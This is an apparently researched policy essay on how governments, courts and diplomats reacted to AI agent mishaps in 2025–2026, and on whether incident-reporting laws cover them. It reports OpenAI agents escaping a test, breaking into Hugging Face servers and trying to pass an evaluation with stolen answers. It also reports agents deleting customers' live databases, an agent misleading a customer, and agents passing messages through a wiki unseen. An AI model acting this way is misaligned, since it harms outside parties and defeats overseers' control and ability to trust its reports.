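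The reply weakens OpenAI's defence, though, because a company can fix a bug in its own product but can't by itself remove a problem that every major developer shares. A shared problem is a reason for rules that cover the whole industry, and OpenAI seemed to accept this when it offered to work with Bonta on safety standards for all developers. The reply also leaves Bonta's main accusation unanswered. Other laboratories may have the same difficulty with their models, but OpenAI still chose to run these tests without its usual monitoring and to restart them after the outage.

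California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, return money that people lost because of them, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000 for each defendant found responsible, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Courts can count violations in other ways, though, and the total could be far higher. An order controlling how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more. According to Reuters, as cited by Beijing Daily, this is the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. It is an example of the fourth step on the ladder of official reactions, enforcement of existing law, and required no new statute.

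### The Kill Switch Act, and what had become law

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

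Lieu and Moran can't have got the idea for the bill from news of the break-in, because the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. The timing still made the bill look like a direct response. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, linked the two in its headline, and the Center for AI Safety wrote that recent events had "prompted" the two members to introduce the bill.

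The break-in may still have affected when they introduced the bill, and it surely helped them get attention. Birkland describes attaching a ready proposal to an event as a strategy for advocates of change. The draft's date also slightly weakens the claim that describing failures as fixable bugs held off regulation. Two legislators from opposite parties were already drafting a law about losing control of AI while developers were still explaining deleted databases as defects or user error.

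The bill had not become law by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, who had just become chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September, including one that would make developers of advanced AI report incidents and submit to outside audits. Barmann notes that a comprehensive federal AI bill had not passed by mid-November either, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

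The White House had a framework for testing advanced models before release, but it was officially voluntary and the administration didn't publish the details. Officials briefed AI companies on it on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The framework didn't begin as a response to the break-in, because a June executive order had already called for one, as Lawfare explained in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

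As of early December 2026, no American statute is known to have passed because of the break-in. Officials had commented, investigated, introduced a bill and sued, but they hadn't produced a new binding rule. This is weak evidence about the effect of developers' explanations, because five months is a short time for a legislature. California's SB 243 on companion chatbots took about nine months from introduction to signature, even with the support of bereaved parents. The lack of a statute does suggest that companies' reassurances were never the only obstacle to regulation, since in this case a developer called its own failure a warning to the world and backed a federal bill, and Congress still hadn't passed one.

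### Why the wording can't take the credit

OpenAI called the break-in an unprecedented incident and then a warning shot, and officials acted repeatedly. No official is known to have acted a year earlier, when Replit responded to the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database with a list of product repairs. This contrast fits the claim that describing failures as fixable bugs held off regulation, but it is weak evidence because the two events have little in common apart from involving agents.

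| | Replit, July 2025 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | A customer who had chosen to use the agent | An outside company that hadn't agreed to the test |
| Harm | A deleted database, which the customer recovered | Dozens of compromised servers, stolen credentials and some private data |
| Agents involved | One | About 700 |
| Developer's description | Unacceptable, with product repairs | Unprecedented, with repairs; later a warning shot |
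| Possible legal problem | Mostly a contract between vendor and customer | Unauthorised access to other people's systems |
| Official reaction | None known | Letters, inquiries and a state lawsuit |

Any of the first three differences might have been enough. An outside victim probably matters a great deal, because a developer can't blame user error when the victim wasn't a user. Hugging Face hadn't ignored a warning, chosen the wrong permissions or given up its right to complain about OpenAI's test. Congress and state prosecutors are also used to dealing with hacking, so they didn't need a new theory of AI to see why the break-in concerned them. Ogles and Ramirez wrote as leaders of a cybersecurity subcommittee.

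Political attention had changed as well. In the same week that Hawley opened his investigation, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, then put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. Hawley used both warnings in his letter and said his investigation would cover "existential risk" along with the break-in. Without them, he might have written a shorter letter or none at all. The warnings cannot have influenced the officials who wrote in July and early August, but several companies were discovering similar intrusions at the time.

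OpenAI's wording partly depended on what had happened. Hugging Face had found the attack independently and published an account of it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had investigators and records, so it could have contradicted a statement that played the attack down. OpenAI therefore had less freedom to call this a minor bug than Amazon had with the Kiro outage, which affected Amazon's own tool and for which Amazon held the internal report. If serious incidents force companies to use serious language and also prompt officials to react, the language and the reactions will appear together even when the language has no effect.

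Letters, a briefing request and a bill all followed OpenAI's first post, even though it listed repairs. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the claim, that promising repairs is enough to keep officials quiet after any failure. It is weaker evidence against the milder claim that such promises reduce the response, because the post also called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", a phrase Ogles and Ramirez quoted in their own description. A drier statement, saying that a flaw in some package software had let a test reach the internet, might have drawn fewer letters in the first fortnight. That effect would probably not have lasted after Reuters reported that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack, or after it emerged that hundreds of agents had taken part.

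Anthropic and Meta are fairer comparisons for OpenAI than Replit is, because they also disclosed intrusions by their own models that summer. The political climate was therefore roughly the same for all three, and researchers could check whether the company with the calmest statement got the fewest questions. Casar's group wrote to both OpenAI and Anthropic, while California's suit names only OpenAI. But unless the intrusions did similar damage, that difference could be due to the damage rather than to what the companies said.

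## The diplomatic record: what moved states to talk about AI

The officials who investigated and sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in were dealing with a company in their own country. Talks between states are the highest level of official reaction, and the most important ones in 2026 began for a reason other than the break-in. The United States and China agreed in May to discuss AI, two months before the break-in and five weeks after Anthropic announced a model it would not release because of the model's hacking ability.

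### Summits, the UN and the OECD

Governments have held a series of AI summits since November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They warned that the most capable models could cause serious or catastrophic harm, through misuse or because people lost control of them. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened users earlier that year, but the signatories cited no particular failure. The declaration is mostly about what future models might do, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

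In Seoul six months later, ministers added the risk of a model evading human oversight, and leading developers promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The mood had changed by the Paris summit in February 2025. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Replit's agent didn't delete Lemkin's database until that July, so companies' explanations of coding-agent mishaps can't have caused the change. India hosted the next summit in February 2026, called it the AI Impact Summit, and emphasised wider access to AI and its use in development.

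UN member states also planned their dialogue on AI governance before the break-in. They committed to it in September 2024, largely to give countries without leading AI companies a say. In August 2025, almost a year before the break-in, the General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva.

In February 2025 the OECD published a common format for reporting AI incidents, so that officials could compare records from different countries. This could help them notice a pattern in failures that companies had treated as separate defects. But the format is voluntary, and the OECD designed it before the best-known deletions by AI agents.

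### Geneva in 2024

When President Biden and President Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023, they agreed to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the Geneva meeting on military uses of AI was a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. As a result, the discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

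In late 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made his restraint depend on the other's. The leaders negotiated the timing and context of the announcement, but each was stating a policy he already favoured. The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026, according to the aisafetychina newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

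### Mythos and the Beijing summit

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software, and that it would not give the public access to the model. Selected organisations could use it to secure their own systems under a programme called Project Glasswing, which had 150 members in 15 countries by July. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander call the April announcement "the turning point" in the effort to restart US–China talks.

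President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), includes 200 Boeing aircraft and renewed access for American beef, but doesn't mention AI. The public learned about the AI agreement mainly from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists. On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The protocol was Bessent's account of what the talks would produce. He expected them within four to eight weeks, but they didn't start for four months.

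Bessent's stated aim fits the Mythos explanation well, because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous when an attacker gets hold of it. On the day Trump arrived, one of China's most respected foreign-policy think tanks also published an essay citing Mythos as an example of the growing risks.

However, people in China were asking for talks before Mythos was known. According to aisafetychina, Zhao Hai, a scholar at a state research academy, called in January for official talks to resume, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. Some American officials also had another motive. Reuters' sources in the Trump administration, cited in a Fudan University article, said the president's diplomats wanted channels of communication to avoid accidental conflicts. Mythos probably made the talks more urgent, but it wasn't why people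 first wanted them.

None of these people gave an agent mishap as a reason, although the PocketOS deletion was less than three weeks old when Trump landed.

The Mythos episode somewhat supports the idea that companies' descriptions matter. Anthropic called its own product dangerous, and within weeks two governments had agreed to talk. But Anthropic was describing an ability, whereas Replit was describing an accident that had already happened to one customer. China also had a reason to worry regardless of Anthropic's wording, because foreign organisations were repairing their software with a tool that Chinese organisations couldn't use.

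### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government also acted at home. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that blocked sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the government sent the company an export-control order that restricted foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. MacCarthy and Schonander report that by mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

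The order was binding, needed no new statute, and followed no known mishap. It also offers limited evidence on whether a company's safeguards reassure officials. Anthropic had added protections against the danger it announced in April, but the government still restricted the model. The safeguards may have influenced officials' eventual decision to release the version that had them, or officials may simply have worried more about the stronger model.

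### From the break-in to an incident channel

Reuters reported on 21 July that the United States and China were planning AI talks for September, citing five people who knew the plans (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack the same day, so the admission can't have prompted the talks, though it could still have changed what the two sides discussed.

There is a little evidence that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents influenced American plans for talks with China. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a September Nikkei report that American officials intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agentic systems. They also wanted laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. "Misuse" normally means that a person has used an agent to do harm, so the term may not cover the Hugging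 Face attack, which nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to carry out. Still, the officials now planned to discuss agents, whereas in May Bessent had spoken only of models.

On 20 September Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted more openness between the world's two leading AI powers, "just like any cross-border activity". He names no incident in the Associated Press report of his remarks (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*).

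Others had suggested something similar before the break-in. Two of the Chinese scholars whose views aisafetychina collected in May, Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong, wanted the countries to have a way to tell each other about AI incidents. By 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, the industry analyst Paul Triolo had also proposed a "crisis management mechanism". The break-in may have advanced an existing idea, as it seems to have done with the AI Kill Switch Act.

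CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) links the words "AI-related incidents" to the broadcaster's own story about further incidents at OpenAI. An editor made that connection, which does not appear in the two governments' announcements of the channel.

Bessent later offered other reasons. *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (The News International, 2026) reports that in early October he spoke of China's sudden epiphany about its open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. In November he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Bessent's October remark and the commentators' theory each make the other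 country look like the one that needed the talks, so I would not put much weight on either as evidence of motive.

One reason Xiao gave for talks was that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an agent escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese ministry, the US government would want the Chinese government to believe that it was an accident and that the developer was fixing it. This explanation might hold off a law at home, but between rival states it could prevent retaliation, which makes it valuable as long as it is true. But a government can only pass on what the developer has told it, and California's trouble with its subpoenas to OpenAI suggests that this might be very little.

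### What other governments did about OpenAI's agents

Australia's inquiry into the OpenAI agent that entered its health websites is a clear case of a government responding to an agent from another country. But an inquiry is only the second step on the ladder, short of raising the matter with Washington.

Poland's letter to the European Commission about Grok looked more like diplomacy, but it concerned a chatbot and relied on a law the two already shared.

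Chinese state-run newspapers covered California's lawsuit against OpenAI, so Beijing could have used it to embarrass the United States. But Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen three days after California sued, and the American accounts of the meeting mention neither the lawsuit nor the break-in. Officials may have discussed both in private.

### Talks, promises and binding commitments

Headlines can make US–China agreements on AI sound firmer than they were. The table separates what the governments did from the reasons they gave.

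| Date | Step | Status | Reason or aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Parallel statements of policy | Keeping that decision with people |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to hold a dialogue on AI | Agreement to talk | Keeping powerful models from non-state actors, according to Bessent |
| June 2026 | US export-control order on Anthropic's models | Binding, but domestic | Limiting foreign access |
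| September 2026 | First AI dialogue under Trump, and agreement on an incident channel | Talks, and a promise to set something up | Common threats and more openness |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree that humans should stay involved in military decisions | Understanding described by Bessent | Preventing AI from starting major military action by itself |

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the first dialogue took place as part of the September trade negotiations. The agenda did not include controls on AI chips, the issue Beijing cared about most.

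The incident channel shows how hard it was to tell a proposal from an agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote on 25 September that the leaders' Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing the channel. China's State Council confirmed it on Saturday in almost the same words, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Yet a week later, Axios still described the notification system as something the United States was going to propose (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Most likely, both sides had accepted the idea but worked out few of the details.

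*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump agreed to a channel with China on AI although he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. He was also reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Officials can apparently agree to talks about AI without being worried about it, so even if companies had completely reassured him, the talks might still have gone ahead. A binding rule would have been much harder to get from him, but he opposed one because of competition with China, not because developers had promised to fix their products.

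BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the November meeting produced an agreement on safety management, but gives no terms. The Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes something narrower. Bessent told an interviewer that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. "Minimum guardrails" may be a loose description of the same understanding, but the phrase isn't good evidence of a second agreement. Bessent's version resembles the 2024 nuclear statement, extended to other military decisions, and neither concerns commercial agents.

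The United States and China were also due to hold another round of the AI dialogue in November. On 23 November the Brookings Institution held an online discussion of how the two countries were "moving forward" with the dialogue and the channel (*What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, 2026). A week earlier, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) had reported that public statements didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

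The governments also had not explained which incidents would qualify. Berkowitz (2026) noted this gap in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* as soon as they announced the channel. Bessent's original proposal covered incidents that could affect national security. The Hugging Face break-in might have met that test if the servers had been Chinese. The loss of a car-rental firm's bookings would not have met it, however Railway described the failure.

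## Whether small mishaps could have triggered regulation under any description

Laws on AI incidents in the United States and the European Union define what a developer must report, so they are a fairer test than an incident channel between rival governments, which was never likely to receive a report of a deleted database. A more alarming description of Replit's deletion might have made a difference if the deletion came close to meeting those legal definitions, but if it fell far short, officials would have had little reason to act whatever Replit called it.

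### What the laws and bills count as an incident

| Measure | Who must report | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
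| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers designated by the US Commerce Department | 7 days | Bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from models that cost over $100 million in computing power | 15 days | Bill |

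The enacted text of SB 53, the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
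4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft.

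New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same four categories but a shorter deadline. The deadline runs from when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

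Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary code for general-purpose models adds reporting deadlines, which the law firm BCLP lists as two days for critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must also look for incidents in press reports and incident databases, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

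The two American bills have lower thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, circumvent safeguards or gain unauthorised access, even if the attempts harmed nobody. The bill also covers near misses, where a serious incident was reasonably likely and only luck or somebody else's conduct prevented it. But a near miss counts only if it would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety.

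TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the other bill's triggers as a loss-of-control event, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The definition of loss of control in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has no minimum level of harm. It covers a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, including by disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context". However, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately look for a system's flaws.

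### Four events under five definitions

Some of these events happened before any of the laws took effect. The table assumes that each measure had been in force and had applied to the model involved.

| Event | SB 53 and RAISE | EU AI Act and code | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No | Probably not | Possibly, if the agent's false statements count as deceiving an operator | Possibly, as loss of control |
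| PocketOS, April 2026 | No | Probably not | Possibly, as unauthorised access | Possibly, as loss of control |
| Amazon's Kiro outage, December 2025 | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Probably not | Unclear, because the main model was unreleased | Yes | Unclear, because it began in a test |

No wording could have brought the two deletions or the Kiro outage under SB 53. They killed and injured nobody. A deleted database might count as a loss, since SB 53 includes intangible property, but the losses were far below the billion-dollar threshold. The fourth category of incident requires no harm, but it covers models that deceive their developer, and Replit's agent misled a customer. Railway wouldn't have had to report the PocketOS deletion in any case, because the duty falls on companies that train frontier models.

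Under the two bills, how a developer describes a failure could matter a great deal. Suppose an agent falsely tells a customer that his data is permanently lost. The developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department if it considered the statement deceptive. But if it considers the statement a hallucination, it may conclude that the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone and that it has nothing to report. The developer would make that judgement first, and perhaps alone, so a law with a low threshold could give companies a new reason to call a failure a bug.

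Read literally, the Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control might cover an agent that deletes a car-rental firm's bookings, yet the bill's exclusion for structured testing might leave out about 700 agents attacking another company. OpenAI's critics could reply that the testing stopped being structured once the agents were on somebody else's servers, but the bill doesn't settle whether it did.

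### How the break-in slipped past SB 53

The break-in caused no known deaths or injuries and did far less than a billion dollars in damage, so it falls outside the first three categories in SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) therefore focuses on the fourth, which has three conditions.

The agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. Or they may have been using every available means to finish a task, without trying to hide anything. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports.

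Arnold and Llerena think the second condition was arguably met. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit hacking on set tasks, and as far as they knew, OpenAI hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says flatly that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the law's text, which excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer.

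The third condition is the hardest to meet, because a theft of test answers would have to demonstrate a materially greater risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't judge that risk without the information a report would contain. Even a mandatory report would have given them little information, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

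Earlier versions of both state laws were broader. An early New York State Senate draft of the RAISE Act covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and the critical failure of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The committee says lawmakers made these and other changes to address opponents' concerns. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

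The committee was considering the amended bill on 11 September 2025, less than two months after Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database. Anyone arguing for a broader definition could have cited that failure. The legislature narrowed the definition anyway, and the recorded reason was opposition to the bill, not confidence that companies had fixed their products.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the break-in that he still thought the law was strong. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that by September he was calling the gap a mistake. By then OpenAI had asked California to extend the law to models in training and testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past an outside party's security and expose its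 confidential information. An expert told Fortune (2026) that such a rule might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. The rule would have covered the break-in, but still not the deletion of a customer's database.

### The case that the wording made no difference

Legislators who took AI risk seriously wrote these definitions, and they set the threshold at mass casualties or a billion dollars. In one of the largest single losses in the incident catalogues, an agent sent $441,000 in cryptocurrency to a stranger. Reaching SB 53's threshold would take more than 2,200 transfers of that size, all in a single incident. A thousand separate deletions at a thousand small firms would not qualify, even if everyone involved described them as disasters.

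Recoverable business losses are also a weak reason for a law. PocketOS could recover data from Railway's offsite copies, move its own backups and choose another vendor. A legislator who proposed a bill on its behalf would have to explain why contracts, insurance and better engineering weren't enough. Replit's main repair, separating test data from live data, seems to work, and a sensible regulator would have ordered the same change.

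Even the break-in has apparently produced no American statute, so it is hard to believe that Railway could have got one passed by describing a nine-second deletion in more frightening terms.

Legislatures do sometimes respond to losses that involve no deaths. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. The legislature passed that law in 2002, months after intruders got into a state payroll database covering about 265,000 employees. The victims were individuals rather than businesses, and they included legislators who could vote on the bill. Even so, a duty to report can follow a fairly modest event.

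### Near misses, and the crash behind aviation's reporting system

The opposing argument is that an event's importance depends on what people can learn from it as well as on how much harm it does. In American aviation, pilots and air-traffic controllers report their mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, removes names from the reports, looks for recurring hazards and warns the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

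The system grew out of the crash of TWA flight 514 on 1 December 1974. A controller had cleared the flight to approach Dulles airport, near Washington, and the crew thought this meant they could descend to 1,800 feet, which was too low for the ground ahead. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

About six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, and United warned its own pilots but had no established way to pass the warning on to TWA. After the crash, the FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA began collecting the reports in 1976.

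United found the cause and protected its own people, as a responsible software company does after a failure, but this did not help TWA's passengers. Similarly, Replit separated its databases in 2025, and nine months later PocketOS lost its data through other companies' products. A shared record might have led someone to ask why coding agents in general could destroy live data without confirmation. Nobody is responsible for asking that if each company reports only that it has solved its own problem.

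A fatal crash was needed partly because the few people who knew about United's near miss thought the matter was closed. Until TWA's crew made the same error and died, someone could also reasonably have blamed the near miss on one careless crew. And the FAA had to give up some of its power to punish pilots, which is easier to justify after 92 deaths. The history supports the argument that local fixes hide patterns, but it also suggests that near misses seldom lead people to create the systems needed to learn from them.

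The comparison with aviation is limited because the FAA already had authority over pilots, so pilots had reason to value its offer of leniency. Most vendors of coding agents have no comparable regulator. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report incidents, but would generally bar governments from using the reports to regulate them or take enforcement action against them. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary reporting hub for AI, inspired partly by the aviation system.

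The deletions were also much less hidden than United's near miss. Lemkin and Crane disclosed theirs, and public databases recorded both, so officials could have noticed a pattern if they had looked. Reporting would add more where companies keep the evidence to themselves, as Amazon did with its account of the Kiro outage, but it would still depend on companies noticing their agents' failures. In 2026 OpenAI's agents spent two months passing messages through a dormant German wiki, and outside researchers discovered it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI eventually filed a report in Brussels, although nobody had demonstrated measurable harm.

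### What a different description might have produced

A reporting duty is the most plausible outcome. Reporting is a small burden on companies, and politicians were already interested. Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, about two weeks before the break-in (LegiScan, 2026). An earlier proposal for the US Defense Department, described in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, would have covered events that "could foreseeably cause" unintended harm.

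If Replit, Cursor and Amazon had all described their failures as near misses that other companies should learn from, supporters of SB 53 would have had a better argument for keeping the broader definition. They might still have lost, because the companies opposing it had their own reasons. A voluntary scheme, or a few more sponsors for Moran's bill, seems more realistic than a different California law. Two Democrats joined the bill in August, as PolicyRisk's *HR9477* shows, but that was after the break-in.

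A restriction on agents is much less likely. A rule requiring a person's confirmation before an agent irreversibly deletes live data would be sensible, but it would affect products that many businesses already use, and developers would fight it harder than a reporting form. In September 2026, California's governor ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, but LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the order to alarm over rogue AI, two months after agents had attacked an outside company. China reportedly restricted OpenClaw without a disaster or a dramatic explanation, but limiting what government employees may install is far easier than imposing a rule on every vendor.

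The incident would not have led to an agreement between states. The dispute between Lemkin and Replit over the lost records concerned one company's product, and no foreign government had a stake in it. Even a candid statement that nobody knew how to make agents obey a code freeze would have given diplomats nothing to negotiate. They might have seen it as a sign of what agents could one day do to a bank or a power grid, but they had been discussing such dangers since 2023.
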